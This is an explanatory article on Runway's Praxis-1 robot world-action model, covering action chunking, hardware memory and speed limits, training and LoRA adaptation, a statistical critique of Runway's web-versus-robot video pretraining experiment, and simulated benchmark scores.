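Shorter action chunks also make it easier for the robot to switch between conflicting plans. An arm that can pass a bottle on either side might start left, switch to the right and hesitate in front of the bottle if it replans every few actions. A longer chunk keeps the arm on one side long enough to get past. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, credit action chunking with this consistency over time.

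The best plan length depends on the task. An arm moving a mug across an empty table can safely follow a long plan, but one taking something from a person's hand should look again much sooner. Actions later in a plan are also harder to predict, particularly after the gripper touches an object, because a small error in the grip can change what follows.

### When the next plan is late

The program can keep the robot from standing still by computing the next plan while the robot carries out the current one. With a computing time of 0.4 seconds, the program has to take new pictures while at least six actions remain in the queue. When the new plan is ready, the time for its first six actions has already passed, so the program drops them and continues with the seventh.

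The new plan may not continue smoothly from the old one. The robot has spent those 0.4 seconds following the old plan, so it may be some distance from where the seventh action of the new plan should start. If it is, the robot jerks when it switches plans. Black and colleagues say that slow models cause either pauses or jerky movements where chunks meet, and that these movements are unlike anything in the training data. The next set of pictures then shows a situation the model has not learned to handle.

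Their solution, real-time chunking, determines which old actions the robot will carry out before the new plan is ready and fixes them at the start of the new chunk. The model then denoises the remaining actions so that they continue smoothly from the fixed ones, much as an image generator can fill in the missing part of a photograph. The method works with existing diffusion and flow-matching VLAs without retraining. Praxis-1 also generates its actions by removing noise, so a similar method could work for it, but a joint model would also have to keep its predicted video consistent with the fixed actions.

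No such method can help if computing a plan takes longer than the movement it covers. If Praxis-1 needed two seconds to compute a 1.6-second plan, all 24 actions would be out of date by the time the plan was ready. The robot would have to stop and wait for each plan before carrying it out, so it would move for 1.6 of every 3.6 seconds, or 44% of the time. This might be tolerable for a ball lying on a table, but it would fail with parcels on a moving conveyor belt, because each parcel would have moved on while the robot waited.

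So the policy must compute each new plan within 1.6 seconds if the robot is to move without stopping. In practice the limit is lower, because taking the full 1.6 seconds would mean following each plan to its end. A simulator can hide this problem by freezing the scene while the policy computes, which lets a slow model score as well as a fast one.

### Fitting 27 billion parameters into memory

The model has to fit in the processor's memory before speed matters. Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so Praxis-1's 27 billion parameters need 54 GB. They can store each parameter less precisely, which is called quantisation, to reduce this to 27 GB at 8 bits per parameter or 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

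Runway says Praxis-1 runs "out of the box" on NVIDIA hardware and lists five examples. The table shows how much memory a standard version of each has, and how much would remain after loading the weights.

| Hardware | Memory | Left at 16 bits | Left at 8 bits | Left at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (data centre) | about 180 GB | 126 GB | 153 GB | 166.5 GB |
| H100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 26 GB | 53 GB | 66.5 GB |
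| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 96 GB | 42 GB | 69 GB | 82.5 GB |
| RTX 5090 (consumer card) | 32 GB | does not fit | 5 GB | 18.5 GB |
| Jetson Thor (on the robot) | 128 GB | 74 GB | 101 GB | 114.5 GB |

The remaining memory has to hold the intermediate results of each pass, and normally also the autoencoder and the network that reads the instruction. The 5 GB left on an RTX 5090 at 8 bits would therefore be tight. On Jetson Thor, the remaining memory also has to hold the robot's other software, because the main processor and the graphics processor share memory.

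Praxis-1 can run on an RTX 5090 only if the software compresses the weights or keeps some of them outside the card. Runway lists the card in its release post but doesn't say which method the release uses. Keeping some weights in the computer's main memory preserves their precision but slows the model down. At 16 bits, at least 22 GB would have to stay there, and a current connection to the card moves at most about 64 GB a second. Fetching those weights would take about a third of a second, so five denoising passes would use up the whole 1.6 seconds if each had to fetch them.

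How Praxis-1 chooses its experts affects how many weights must stay loaded. If it had one expert for high noise and another for low noise, as Wan 2.2 does, the program could load the first, finish the early steps and then swap in the second, moving weights only a couple of times per plan. If a router chose the experts instead, the thousands of pieces in a video clip would together probably use every expert on every pass, so almost all the weights would have to stay loaded.

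Quantisation avoids the transfers but rounds the weights. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so engineers store extra scaling factors with the weights to limit the error, which makes the actual file somewhat larger than 13.5 GB. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* describes how to run another robot policy, Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5, in a 4-bit format. But a success rate measured at 16 bits may not hold at 4, since a small rounding error could make the gripper miss a handle. A compressed Praxis-1 would therefore need new tests on the robot.

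### How fast does it run?

Runway's release post gives no speed for any of the five processors, so it doesn't show whether each can run Praxis-1 fast enough to keep up with a robot. The post says that all its demonstration videos play at normal speed, which suggests that the robots in them did not wait long between plans, but it does not say which hardware computed the plans. In Runway's September announcement, the clips from Noble Machines and Standard Bots played at double speed.

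Jetson Thor is the hardest case and the most interesting, because a robot that carries its own computer doesn't depend on a network connection. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Jetson AGX Thor dev kit for physical AI and robotics*, Jetson Thor draws at most 130 watts and can do up to 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second. A model running at 16 bits would get far fewer operations a second.

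Memory speed sets another limit. Thor's memory supplies about 273 GB a second, so reading 54 GB of weights takes 0.2 seconds. If every denoising pass needed all the weights, eight passes would take about 1.6 seconds even if the arithmetic took no time. With the weights stored at 4 bits, eight passes would take at least 0.4 seconds. A design like Wan 2.2's, which splits the model into two experts by noise level, would roughly halve these times because each pass would read only one expert.

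NVIDIA reports that its much smaller Cosmos 3 Edge policy, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 1.53 seconds to compute each chunk on Thor. Each chunk contains 32 actions, according to *NVIDIA Puts a 4B World Model on the Robot*, and lasts about 2.1 seconds at 15 commands a second, so the next chunk can be ready before the current one ends. Praxis-1 has almost seven times as many parameters, and its chunks cover only 1.6 seconds. To move a robot without pauses on Thor, it would need to cut computing time substantially through some combination of a small share of active parameters, fewer denoising passes, lower precision and less video per plan.

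Such savings are plausible because Runway had already built video models that respond to a user in real time, including Solaris and GWM Worlds 2. The release also works with vLLM-Omni, software for efficiently running models that handle images, video and other data. Still, a robot maker should take Runway's hardware list as showing only which processors can load and run Praxis-1, and time a full control cycle before choosing one.

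The computer can also be separate from the robot. A workstation beside an industrial arm can use an RTX PRO 6000, which has enough memory for the full 16-bit weights, and it doesn't need a battery. With Reactor's hosted version, the robot maker doesn't need a large processor, but images must be sent to a server and actions sent back. A delay of a tenth of a second would be small compared with a 1.6-second plan. A dropped connection is more serious because the robot has at most 1.6 seconds of queued movement left, after which it needs a safe way to stop.

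## How was Praxis-1 trained, and how is it adapted to a new robot?

Praxis-1 learned a good deal about moving objects from Runway's training on video and, apparently, on recordings from robots. That training probably didn't include the particular robot made by a company that downloads the model, so the company has to supply its own demonstrations to adapt the model to that robot.

### From Gen-4.5 to Praxis-1

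Runway made each of its three GWM-1 world models by training the video generator Gen-4.5 further on data for one purpose, according to *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The training also made each model generate video frame by frame, so that it can respond to control inputs. In December 2025 the three were still separate models, though Runway said it was working toward a single base model.

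GWM Robotics takes a robot's actions as its control inputs. Given a camera image and a planned movement, it generates what the camera would record if the robot made that movement, so it predicts p(video | now, actions). Developers can use it to help test a policy by changing the movement and comparing the results. But a policy receives an instruction and has to find the actions itself, so Praxis-1 predicts p(video, actions | now, instruction). GWM Robotics therefore needed more training before it could control a robot.

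It is less clear how Praxis-1 was developed from these models. Runway says Praxis-1 is built on "the same large-scale video pretraining" as its general world models. This could mean that Runway started from the weights of Gen-4.5 or GWM Robotics, or that it trained a new network on the same video. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) lists Gen-4.5 and GWM-1 among the models that share a base with Praxis-1, but it is an AI-generated summary of a trade-press article, so it adds little evidence.

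Starting from existing weights seems more likely, because it costs much less than repeating the pretraining and Runway had already built GWM-1 that way. Comparing the models' sizes doesn't help, because Runway had not disclosed GWM-1's parameter count when *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* appeared. In either case, Praxis-1 benefits from work that Runway's commercial video business already pays for.

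### What the model learns from video

The model first learns to predict general video. Runway emphasises third-person footage in its announcement but doesn't give the total amount. The chart in the announcement goes up to 1,000 hours, but that figure comes from an experiment comparing web video with robot video, and commercial video generators are trained on far more.

Runway says that by generating realistic physics, its models learn how objects behave, how hands move, and what a task looks like partway through. For example, a robot packing a bag makes a new plan at least every 1.6 seconds, and each time it has to recognise from the camera images how full the bag already is. A model that has seen many half-packed bags should be better at this.

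Pretraining can use data other than video. Black Forest Labs pretrained the base of FLUX 3 Action mostly on video, but also on images and audio, and then trained it on video and actions together.

### What the robot data adds

The second stage uses robot recordings that include the commands sent to the robot. The model now has to predict these commands as well as the video, so it can learn which commands produce which motions.

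Runway has said less about this stage than about the video. In its release post, it doesn't name any robot datasets or say how many hours of robot data it used. Runway later tested fine-tuning on Google's RT-1 robot, which it says "never appeared in its training data". This implies that other robots did. Le Fil Robotique reports that the training tasks ranged from lifting cans to packing gift bags.

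Praxis-1's robot training data may have come from the public DROID collection, though this is a guess. NVIDIA used DROID to train a policy for RoboLab, a simulated benchmark on which Runway also tested Praxis-1. DROID's demonstrations come from a Franka arm, and Spider's Web reports that Praxis-1's tests on real hardware included a Franka arm. Knowing the source of the data would help robot makers, because a robot that resembles those in the training data should need fewer new demonstrations.

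Other developers' figures give some idea of how much data is involved. According to Le Fil Robotique, τ₀-WM, another model that predicts video and actions together, was trained on about 27,300 hours of data. That total covers teleoperation, recordings made with a handheld gripper, first-person video of people, and both successful and failed attempts. The data can also be narrow. *From Video to Action* reports that picking up and putting down objects made up more than 98% of the robot recordings 1X used to adapt its video model to NEO.

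Combining recordings from many robots is harder than combining videos. *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on an NVIDIA model for humanoids, says that because robots differ in their sensors, joints and control methods, their data forms "data islands" rather than one large dataset.

An experiment with NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 suggests that pooling is still worthwhile. NVIDIA trained two policies on the same DROID data, with the same method and computing budget. The policy that started from the base Cosmos 3 model succeeded in 28.1% of attempts on RoboLab, compared with 36.8% for the one that started from a version already trained on actions in several domains.

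NVIDIA calls this clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture. That is an odd conclusion, because the difference it describes between the two policies is in their earlier training. The result is better evidence that learning from other machines' actions helps, even when the final robot data stays the same. (The second policy also had more training in total, which may account for some of the gain.)

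If Praxis-1 adapts quickly to a new robot, part of the reason may be the robot data it had already seen rather than video pretraining. Separating the two effects would require a version of Praxis-1 that was adapted to the new robot directly after video pretraining, with no other robot data in between.

### Thirty minutes of examples

In the last stage, a developer fine-tunes the model on demonstrations from one robot. In the best-documented example, Noble Machines' humanoid learned to handle wooden planks from half an hour of demonstrations. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) and *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) both take this figure from the same trade-press article, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

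Half an hour is very little data. If each example lasted 20 seconds, there would be 90 of them. At 15 commands a second, they would contain 27,000 commands. A 24-action chunk could start at almost any of these, so the model would have nearly 27,000 overlapping chunks to train on. But neighbouring chunks are almost identical, and all 90 examples show the same job. The half-hour figure is for one task on one robot, and is little guide to how much data a robot would need for fifty tasks.

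Runway says that "a single Praxis-1 checkpoint", meaning one saved copy of the model's weights, has adapted to several types of robot. According to O'Shei, the partners adapted the same base weights to the humanoid, the industrial arm and the warehouse robot. Each robot therefore ended up with its own version of the model, and there is no reason to expect the humanoid's version to work on the industrial arm.

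### What a new robot changes

Even if the task stays the same, a new robot changes the relation between what the cameras show and what the commands do.

Suppose a developer moves the camera 5 cm to the right. With a typical lens (a focal length of 600 pixels), a mug one metre away appears 600 × 0.05 / 1 = 30 pixels further left in the image. A policy still calibrated to the old position will reach about 5 cm to the left of the mug, which is enough to miss the handle or knock the mug over.

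**Number of joints.** A typical six-joint arm can place its gripper at a given point and angle with only a few sets of joint angles. An arm with seven joints can usually swing its elbow while the gripper stays still, so many sets of joint angles fit the same picture of the gripper. The model has to learn from the demonstrations which ones the operators prefer. Adding a second arm roughly doubles the number of commands, and the model also has to keep the two arms from colliding.

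**Action scale.** Developers usually rescale commands to a standard range, such as −1 to 1. If 1 stands for 5 cm on one robot and 20 cm on another, a command of 0.10 moves the first gripper half a centimetre and the second two centimetres. Timing can cause similar trouble. If a plan of 24 actions is meant to take 1.6 seconds, a robot that takes 30 commands a second would finish it in 0.8 seconds, moving twice as fast as intended.

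Software can correct scale and timing with simple arithmetic if the developer knows the right values. But the model needs demonstrations to learn how the camera's view relates to the joints.

Knowledge about the objects should carry over to a new robot, since a mug is still rigid and a towel still sags whichever robot picks them up. A finished task also looks much the same, with the ball in the box. Pai and colleagues make this argument for their own system, mimic-video. They argue that pretraining on video covers both what a scene means and how it moves, so only low-level control remains to be learned.

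The division is only approximate, because what happens to an object depends partly on the gripper. Rubber fingertips hold a wet glass that metal ones would drop, and a hand can lift a plank in ways that a two-fingered gripper can't. Some of what the model learned from watching people will be wrong for a particular robot, and fine-tuning has to correct it.

Moving the same robot to a new place should be easier, since its commands keep their meaning. In September, Runway showed one policy working in a studio with controlled lighting and on a kitchen counter, without retraining. It showed this only on video and gave no success rate for either place.

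### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change any of Praxis-1's 27 billion weights, whereas LoRA leaves them fixed and trains small corrections to some of them.

Most of a transformer's weights sit in large matrices, which are tables of numbers that the network multiplies its data by. Let W be one of these matrices. LoRA replaces it with

W' = W + (α/r)·BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The number r, called the rank, is the width of B and the height of A. The developer chooses r, and also α, which sets the strength of the correction. VeOmni's *LoRA Fine-Tuning*, the documentation for a training library, gives an example with r = 64 and α = 32, which halves the correction. Developers normally start with B set to zero, so that the model behaves exactly as it did before until training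 changes it.

Training adjusts fewer numbers because A and B are much smaller than W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B each contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the number in W.

In exchange, LoRA can make only certain kinds of change. Take a 3 × 3 matrix and rank 1, with B = (1, 2, 0) as a column and A = (0.1, 0, −0.3) as a row. Their product is

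| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a multiple of A, so LoRA can't adjust one row independently of the others. A higher rank allows more varied corrections but means training more numbers. LoRA works well when a new task needs a fairly simple adjustment to what the model already does.

For a model as large as Praxis-1, the choice greatly affects the hardware needed. In a common training setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes of memory: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that steady training. A frozen parameter takes only two bytes. The table assumes that LoRA trains 0.8% as many values as the model contains, as in the example above.

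| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Values trained | 27 billion | about 0.2 billion |
| Memory for weights and training data about them | 432 GB | about 57 GB |
| Size of the saved result | 54 GB | about 0.4 GB |

Full fine-tuning would thus need at least six 80 GB H100 processors, while LoRA might fit on one. These are minimum figures, because both methods also need memory for the intermediate results of each training step, which can be large for video. With LoRA, a company with ten kinds of robot could store the original model once and add ten small files, instead of keeping ten full copies. LoRA also needn't slow the robot down, because the software can add BA to W once, before the robot starts.

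Runway says LoRA is enough to adapt Praxis-1 to a new embodiment, new cameras and new tasks. In its release post, Runway doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning or say which method the three partners used. LoRA is the sensible place to start when there is only half an hour of demonstrations. Training all 27 billion weights on 90 examples of one job could easily make the model memorise the examples and lose some of what it learned from video.

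Full fine-tuning makes more sense for a company with a lot of data and an unusual robot. A developer can also combine the two methods by fully training the layers that read the robot's state and output its actions, and using LoRA for the rest. Those layers are small, and a new set of joints may completely change what their inputs and outputs mean.

### Who does the adapting

Before Praxis-1, Runway did much of this adaptation work for its customers. Runway's *Policy Model* describes a service in which the customer supplied demonstrations and Runway's team helped fine-tune GWM-1 for the customer's robot, grippers, cameras and control frequency. The team also set the format of the robot's state to match its joints. The finished policy ran in the cloud. The customer's software sent it camera frames and the robot's state, and received a chunk of actions.

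O'Shei argues that companies with specialised hardware usually have to choose between a closed cloud service and training a small policy from scratch, and that open weights let them avoid both without giving robot data to an outside vendor. This is a real advantage, but according to Runway's *Video Model Licensing* page, paying customers could already fine-tune GWM-1 on their own data and run it on their own machines. With Praxis-1, a robotics company can do the same without a contract with Runway.

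Adapting Praxis-1 to a new robot requires people with the right skills. Runway's release post points developers to tutorials for NeMo Automodel, an NVIDIA training tool, but some mistakes are hard to spot. For example, if a gripper value of 1 means "open" in the recordings but "closed" in the robot's controller, the training error will fall as usual, but the robot will close its gripper before it reaches the mug.

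## Is ordinary web video as good as robot video for pretraining?

An hour of ordinary web video is probably not as good for pretraining as an hour of robot video, though web video may still be better value for money. Runway's evidence that the two are equal comes from one small experiment that is too imprecise to settle the question. Other developers have better evidence that video pretraining helps, but most of them used first-person or robot video, while Runway's claim is about ordinary footage.

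### Runway's experiment

Runway pretrained one series of models on web video and another on video of teleoperated robots, using 10, 100 or 1,000 hours of video for each model. It then fine-tuned the models and measured how far each policy left an object from its target. After 1,000 hours of pretraining, the average error was 16.1 cm with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video.

Runway doesn't print values for 10 hours, but in *Runway Praxis-1*, Park read them off the chart as about 18.2 cm for web video and 18.6 cm for robot video. Each web-video average has a standard error of about 1.1 cm, which is roughly how much the average would typically shift if Runway repeated the same number of trials.

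An error of 16 cm is large enough to leave a tennis ball on the table instead of in a small box. The average may also combine very different results. If each average covers 93 trials, a standard error of 1.1 cm means the standard deviation across trials was about 11 cm (1.1 × √93). Half of the trials could have ended 5 cm from the target and the other half 27 cm away. A drop from 18 cm to 16 cm might mean slightly better aim in every trial or a few fewer dropped objects. A success rate would help distinguish these explanations.

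When Runway repeated the claim in November, its release post cited the technical writeup for support and added no new measurements of its own.

### Does more video help?

Going from 10 to 1,000 hours of web video reduced the error by about 2.1 cm. If the trials at the two amounts were independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(1.1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.56 cm

and the 95% interval is 2.1 ± 1.96 × 1.56, or about −0.9 to 5.1 cm. So the true gain could be large, or there could be none.

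Runway warns in the caption that differences smaller than an error bar are not significant. Park points out that the web-video gain is about as long as a whole bar, which makes it borderline by Runway's rule. But even that rule is too generous, because two independent averages with standard errors of 1.1 cm have to differ by about 3 cm to pass the usual 5% test.

The evidence that more video helps is stronger when both series are combined. Adding robot video over the same range reduced the error by about 2.6 cm. If the robot video averages are as precise as those for web video, the mean gain across the two series is 2.35 cm, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 4.5 cm. This is modest evidence that more video of some kind helps, and weaker evidence that more web video does.

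The effect is also small: each tenfold increase in video reduces the error by only about 1 cm. At that rate, the error would still be about 12 cm with 10 million hours of video. Extending a line that far from three points is guesswork, but it shows how much depends on what happens at larger scales. Because the chart varies only the video, it can't show whether robot data is still the bottleneck.

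### Does web video match robot video?

The 0.1 cm difference at 1,000 hours is too uncertain to show that web and robot video work equally well. If the trials are independent, its 95% interval extends about 3 cm either way, which is more than the gain from a hundredfold increase in web video.

If robot video were really 2.1 cm better, an experiment this size would fail to detect the difference about three times in four. Based on the web-video gain, a difference that large would make 1,000 hours of robot video as useful as about 100,000 hours of web video.

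This is why "no significant difference" doesn't establish equality. To test for equality, Runway could choose in advance a difference too small to matter, such as 1 cm, and check whether the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. An interval of 3 cm either way is too wide to pass.

Pairing the trials might rescue the claim. Runway's error bars cover "93 evaluation pairs", which may mean that the web-trained and robot-trained policies each attempted the same 93 starting arrangements. Some arrangements are harder than others for any policy, and comparing the two policies arrangement by arrangement cancels out much of that variation. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, and both averages have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference becomes

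1.1 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, the interval shrinks to about 2.2 cm either way, and with ρ = 0.9 to about 1 cm, which would be decent evidence that these two models perform alike. Pairing the 10-hour and 1,000-hour trials would also make the estimate of the gain from more video more precise. But the caption doesn't explain what a pair is, and the bars show the error of each average separately, when the standard error of the 93 paired differences would be more useful.

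Even perfect pairing doesn't account for variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce policies of different quality because each starts from different random numbers. If Runway trained only one model for each point on the chart, its error bars are too narrow to support a claim about types of video.

### Missing details that could change the result

The announcement doesn't identify the robot or the placement task. It also doesn't give the amount of robot data used for fine-tuning, which matters because, with enough demonstrations, almost any two starting points will lead to similar policies. A tie after heavy fine-tuning would therefore be weak evidence that web video is as good as robot video, much weaker than a tie after 30 minutes of demonstrations.

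Both lines on the chart are labeled "from scratch", which Runway doesn't explain. This most naturally means that each network started from random weights and had seen no other video. That would be sensible, because starting from Gen-4.5 would hide any effect of 10 extra hours. But roboticists also use the phrase differently. Pai and colleagues describe mimic-video as trained from "scratch" when its action data comes only from the target robot, even though its video model has already learned from internet video. If Runway means something similar, the networks in both series may have started with the same large amount of web video training, and the comparison would show much less.

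The label "teleop robot video" also suggests that pretraining used the video without the operators' commands. If so, the result may show only that an hour of teleoperation video alone is about as useful for pretraining as an hour of web video. A developer who has the commands would normally train on them too.

The largest gap is scale, since the two kinds of video may not remain equally good at the far larger scale of commercial pretraining. Robot recordings tend to repeat the same tables, objects and movements, so additional hours may add less new information. *Open-HumanWAM*, a November 2026 study of pretraining on first-person video, has a section headed "Scaling Diversity, Not Just Hours". A need for diversity would favour web video at large scale, but a random hour of web video may contain only a few minutes of anyone handling an object.

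### Dyna-2 and a million hours of human video

Dyna Robotics ran a much larger test with its WAM, Dyna-2. The company describes Dyna-2 as the first robot model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person human video, which it equates to about 170 years of waking experience. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* (2026), a newsletter article, the company trained the same model on four amounts of video, then trained each version further on robot data and tested it on 14 tasks.

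| Hours of human video | Aggregate score on 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

Before giving the four versions any robot data, Dyna also tested them on 39 other tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. Those scores rose with the amount of video too.

Dyna's result is much stronger evidence than Runway's that more video helps. The first hundredfold increase more than doubled the score, and the gains continued well past the point where Runway's chart stops. Dyna calls the result the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data", which is a slight overstatement, because a scaling law is normally a formula that predicts performance from the amount of data. Scores that rise by 8, 17 and then 8 points show a clear trend, but they are weak evidence for predicting the effect of 10 million hours, Dyna's current target.

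One task shows how misleading a small experiment can be. Dyna-2 never managed to turn a key in a lockbox after 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 hours of video, then succeeded 90% of the time after a million. Anyone who had stopped at 100,000 hours would have concluded that video doesn't teach this skill. (If the lockbox is one of the 14 tasks and all of them count equally, it alone supplied more than 6 of the last 8 points in the table, so the other tasks had nearly stopped improving.)

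Dyna's results don't show that *web* video is enough, though. A camera on a person's head records hands and objects from close up, at about the angle of a camera on a humanoid's head. Runway's claim is about third-person video, where the hands may be small or hidden behind the person's back. Also, none of the reported runs trained on the same number of hours of robot video, so they can't show whether the two kinds of video are equally good.

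### Learning from fewer demonstrations

Video pretraining can also reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. On LIBERO, mimic-video needed five demonstrations per task, while a comparable VLA needed 50. With one demonstration per task, mimic-video succeeded 77% of the time, close to the 79.7% that Diffusion Policy, an older method, reached with all 50. Mimic-video also needed about half as many training steps as the VLA.

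Pai and colleagues found similar savings on real hardware. Their two-armed robot packed parcels in 72.2% of attempts after learning from only 512 demonstrations, which lasted 1 hour and 33 minutes in total. A smaller policy without video pretraining succeeded in 11.0% of attempts with the same single camera, and in 42.6% when it also had cameras on the wrists.

However, the 93 minutes cover only the recordings used to train the part of the system that outputs actions. Pai and colleagues had already fine-tuned the video model on 200 hours of robot video. So their system needs few commands for a new task, but it still benefits from a good deal of robot footage. They compared a video model with a model pretrained on images and text, so their results support starting from video but don't show which kind of video is best. Mimic-video also did worse than the VLA in one simulated test, stacking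 blocks, where it succeeded in 12.5% of attempts and the VLA in 20.8%.

The robot maker mimic later built FLUX-mimic, a successor to mimic-video, on the much larger FLUX 3 from Black Forest Labs (BFL). According to BFL's *FLUX 3 x mimic*, FLUX 3 learned from tens of millions of hours of general video, and video prediction took more than 95% of the compute. As with mimic-video, the developers froze the video model and trained only a small action decoder. The resulting policy beat earlier VLAs and improved further when they fine-tuned the whole system.

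The frozen version is a good test of what the video model learned before robot training, because that training can't change it. But FLUX 3 had also learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects, so general video may not explain all of its performance. The results are also uncertain because the two companies ran only 20 trials per model. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

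BFL also says a training method called Self-Flow let its models reach a given success rate in half the training steps. This compares two ways of training a video model, so it is evidence about the method rather than the amount of video, but it suggests that developers can get more out of the video they already have.

Rhoda AI, another robotics company, pretrains on hundreds of years of web video and then adapts the model to a new task with as little as 20 hours of robot data, according to RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*. This approach is closer to Runway's than Dyna's use of first-person video is. But the example is less controlled, because there is no second policy trained without the web video to show how much that video reduces the need for robot data.

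### Removing the video stage

A more direct way to measure the value of video training is to leave it out and keep everything else the same. *X-World* (2026) tests all four combinations of including or skipping two stages before the final training on LIBERO. One stage adapts a pretrained video model with more video, and the other trains it on robot actions.

| Video adaptation | Action pretraining | Average on LIBERO | Longest LIBERO tasks |
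|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Yes | No | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| No | No | 92.1% | 81.2% |
| No | Yes | 89.5% | 72.4% |

The averages are close to 100%, so the longest tasks are more informative. On those tasks, video adaptation added 13 points without action pretraining and more than 23 points with it. Action pretraining improved results after video adaptation but worsened them without it. *X-World* does not identify the cause. One possibility is that a network unfamiliar with robot scenes has to learn the images and the commands at the same time, and loses some useful video knowledge as it does.

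After these stages, video prediction mattered much less. Dropping it from the final training on LIBERO lowered average success only from 98.5% to 98.3%.

*XPACE* (2026) comes closest to the design of Runway's experiment. It saved copies of a model before video training and after the model had seen an eighth, a quarter, half and all of a video collection. It then trained every copy on robot actions in the same way, starting the new action layers from the same random numbers. The video training made the models better at predicting actions, although the videos had no action labels. But the test compared predictions with recorded commands, so errors couldn't build up as they would when a robot acts on its own. The copy saved before the video training was already a pretrained video model, so *XPACE* measures the benefit of *additional* video.

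*Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) reports the clearest case of little benefit. Its system, WATCH, gives a robot a video of a person doing a task as a reference. The paper compares two ways to pretrain on the same human footage. Ordinary video pretraining trains the model to predict how each clip continues, while WATCH trains it across pairs of clips that show the same task.

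Ordinary pretraining helped under normal conditions. But when the researchers played the reference videos at double speed, too fast for the robot to follow, the model with ordinary pretraining succeeded 30.3% of the time, compared with 30.7% for a model without it, while WATCH kept most of its gain. Whether the same hours of video help can therefore depend on what the model has to predict from them. Perhaps a model that only learns to continue clips picks up a person's timing along with the task, while one that compares two people doing the same task has to learn what their attempts have in common.

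### What robot video adds

A Stanford University study suggests that web and robot video are not interchangeable for pretraining. Wan 2.2 had already been trained on a huge amount of general video, but further training, mostly on a few thousand hours of robot video, raised the video-first policy's success on the longest LIBERO tasks from 68.4% to 97.8%. This training helped the video-first policy nearly as much as the joint one.

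The extra collection contained about 14,640 hours of video, and the researchers used none of its action labels. About half was synthetic robot footage. Ego-Exo4D, the collection's source of ordinary human activity, contributed only 221 hours, according to Stanford University. The 29-point improvement probably came mainly from training on robot footage, although the switch to generating video in sequence may explain part of it. An improvement this large suggests that a policy needs more than general video.

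Another group's project, also called OpenWAM, compares human and robot data directly. In *OpenWAM: An Open, Modular Exploration Towards Systematic World-Action Model Pretraining*, Wang, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models on equal amounts of data from a collection of first-person human video, a collection of robot recordings, or both. The amount was 600 hours, according to the description of one of the models, OpenWAM's *pretrain_robot_only*.

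A mixture of human and robot video worked best. Wang and colleagues conclude that human video exposes a model to a wider range of scenes, while robot recordings teach it which movements it can carry out. This pretraining did little for robots working in the kinds of scene they had trained on. It helped mainly when a policy trained in tidy simulated scenes had to work in randomly altered ones. Runway's chart doesn't separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones, so it could fail to show where varied video helps most.

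Commands also seem to provide useful information that video alone lacks. *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict the video resulting from a given action. Starting from this model gave better policies than starting from a generic video model. Average success was 98.6%, almost the same as the 98.8% from pretraining designed specifically for a policy. The generic model had learned what usually happens next, but it hadn't been trained to connect a particular movement with its result.

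For a robot maker, however, web video can be worth using even if an hour of it is less useful than an hour of robot video. WATCH compares human and robot data by collection cost, assuming that robot data costs about eight times as much, with a range of four to sixteen. At that ratio, human video is worth collecting if an hour of it brings at least an eighth of the benefit of an hour of robot data. Web video may be cheaper still because it already exists. But training on eight hours of web video instead of one hour of robot video takes roughly eight times as much computing, which reduces the saving.

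## How well does Praxis-1 score in simulation?

Praxis-1 succeeded in 555 of 1,200 attempts (46.2%) on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. This is a good result on a hard test, and the best of any model that NVIDIA's leaderboard labels a world action model. But its lead over the next-best world action model is small enough to be luck, and four other systems scored higher. Runway also reports 80.0% on an older benchmark, SimplerEnv, where it compares Praxis-1 only with a policy from 2022.

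Both benchmarks count successes, so their results are easier to interpret than the errors in centimetres from Runway's web-video experiment.

### What RoboLab-120 tests

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing robot policies in a realistic simulator, along with a first set of 120 tasks. Most of the team works at NVIDIA, which has its own policies on the leaderboard. The researchers wrote the tasks by hand. In each one, a robot arm has to move, stack or turn objects on a table. On average, a scene contains nine objects and a task has about two steps.

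The simulated robot copies the real one used to collect the DROID dataset, a seven-joint Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper. It uses one camera on the wrist and one external camera. The policy outputs a position for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper. It attempts every task 10 times, for a total of 1,200 episodes.

RoboLab differs from LIBERO mainly in the policies' training data. Developers usually train a policy on LIBERO's own simulated demonstrations and then test it in nearly identical scenes, which helps explain why so many models score close to 100%. Yang and colleagues say on their project site that RoboLab is designed for policies trained only on real-world data. All the policies in their paper were fine-tuned on DROID. NVIDIA doesn't state on its leaderboard whether later entrants must also avoid simulated training data.

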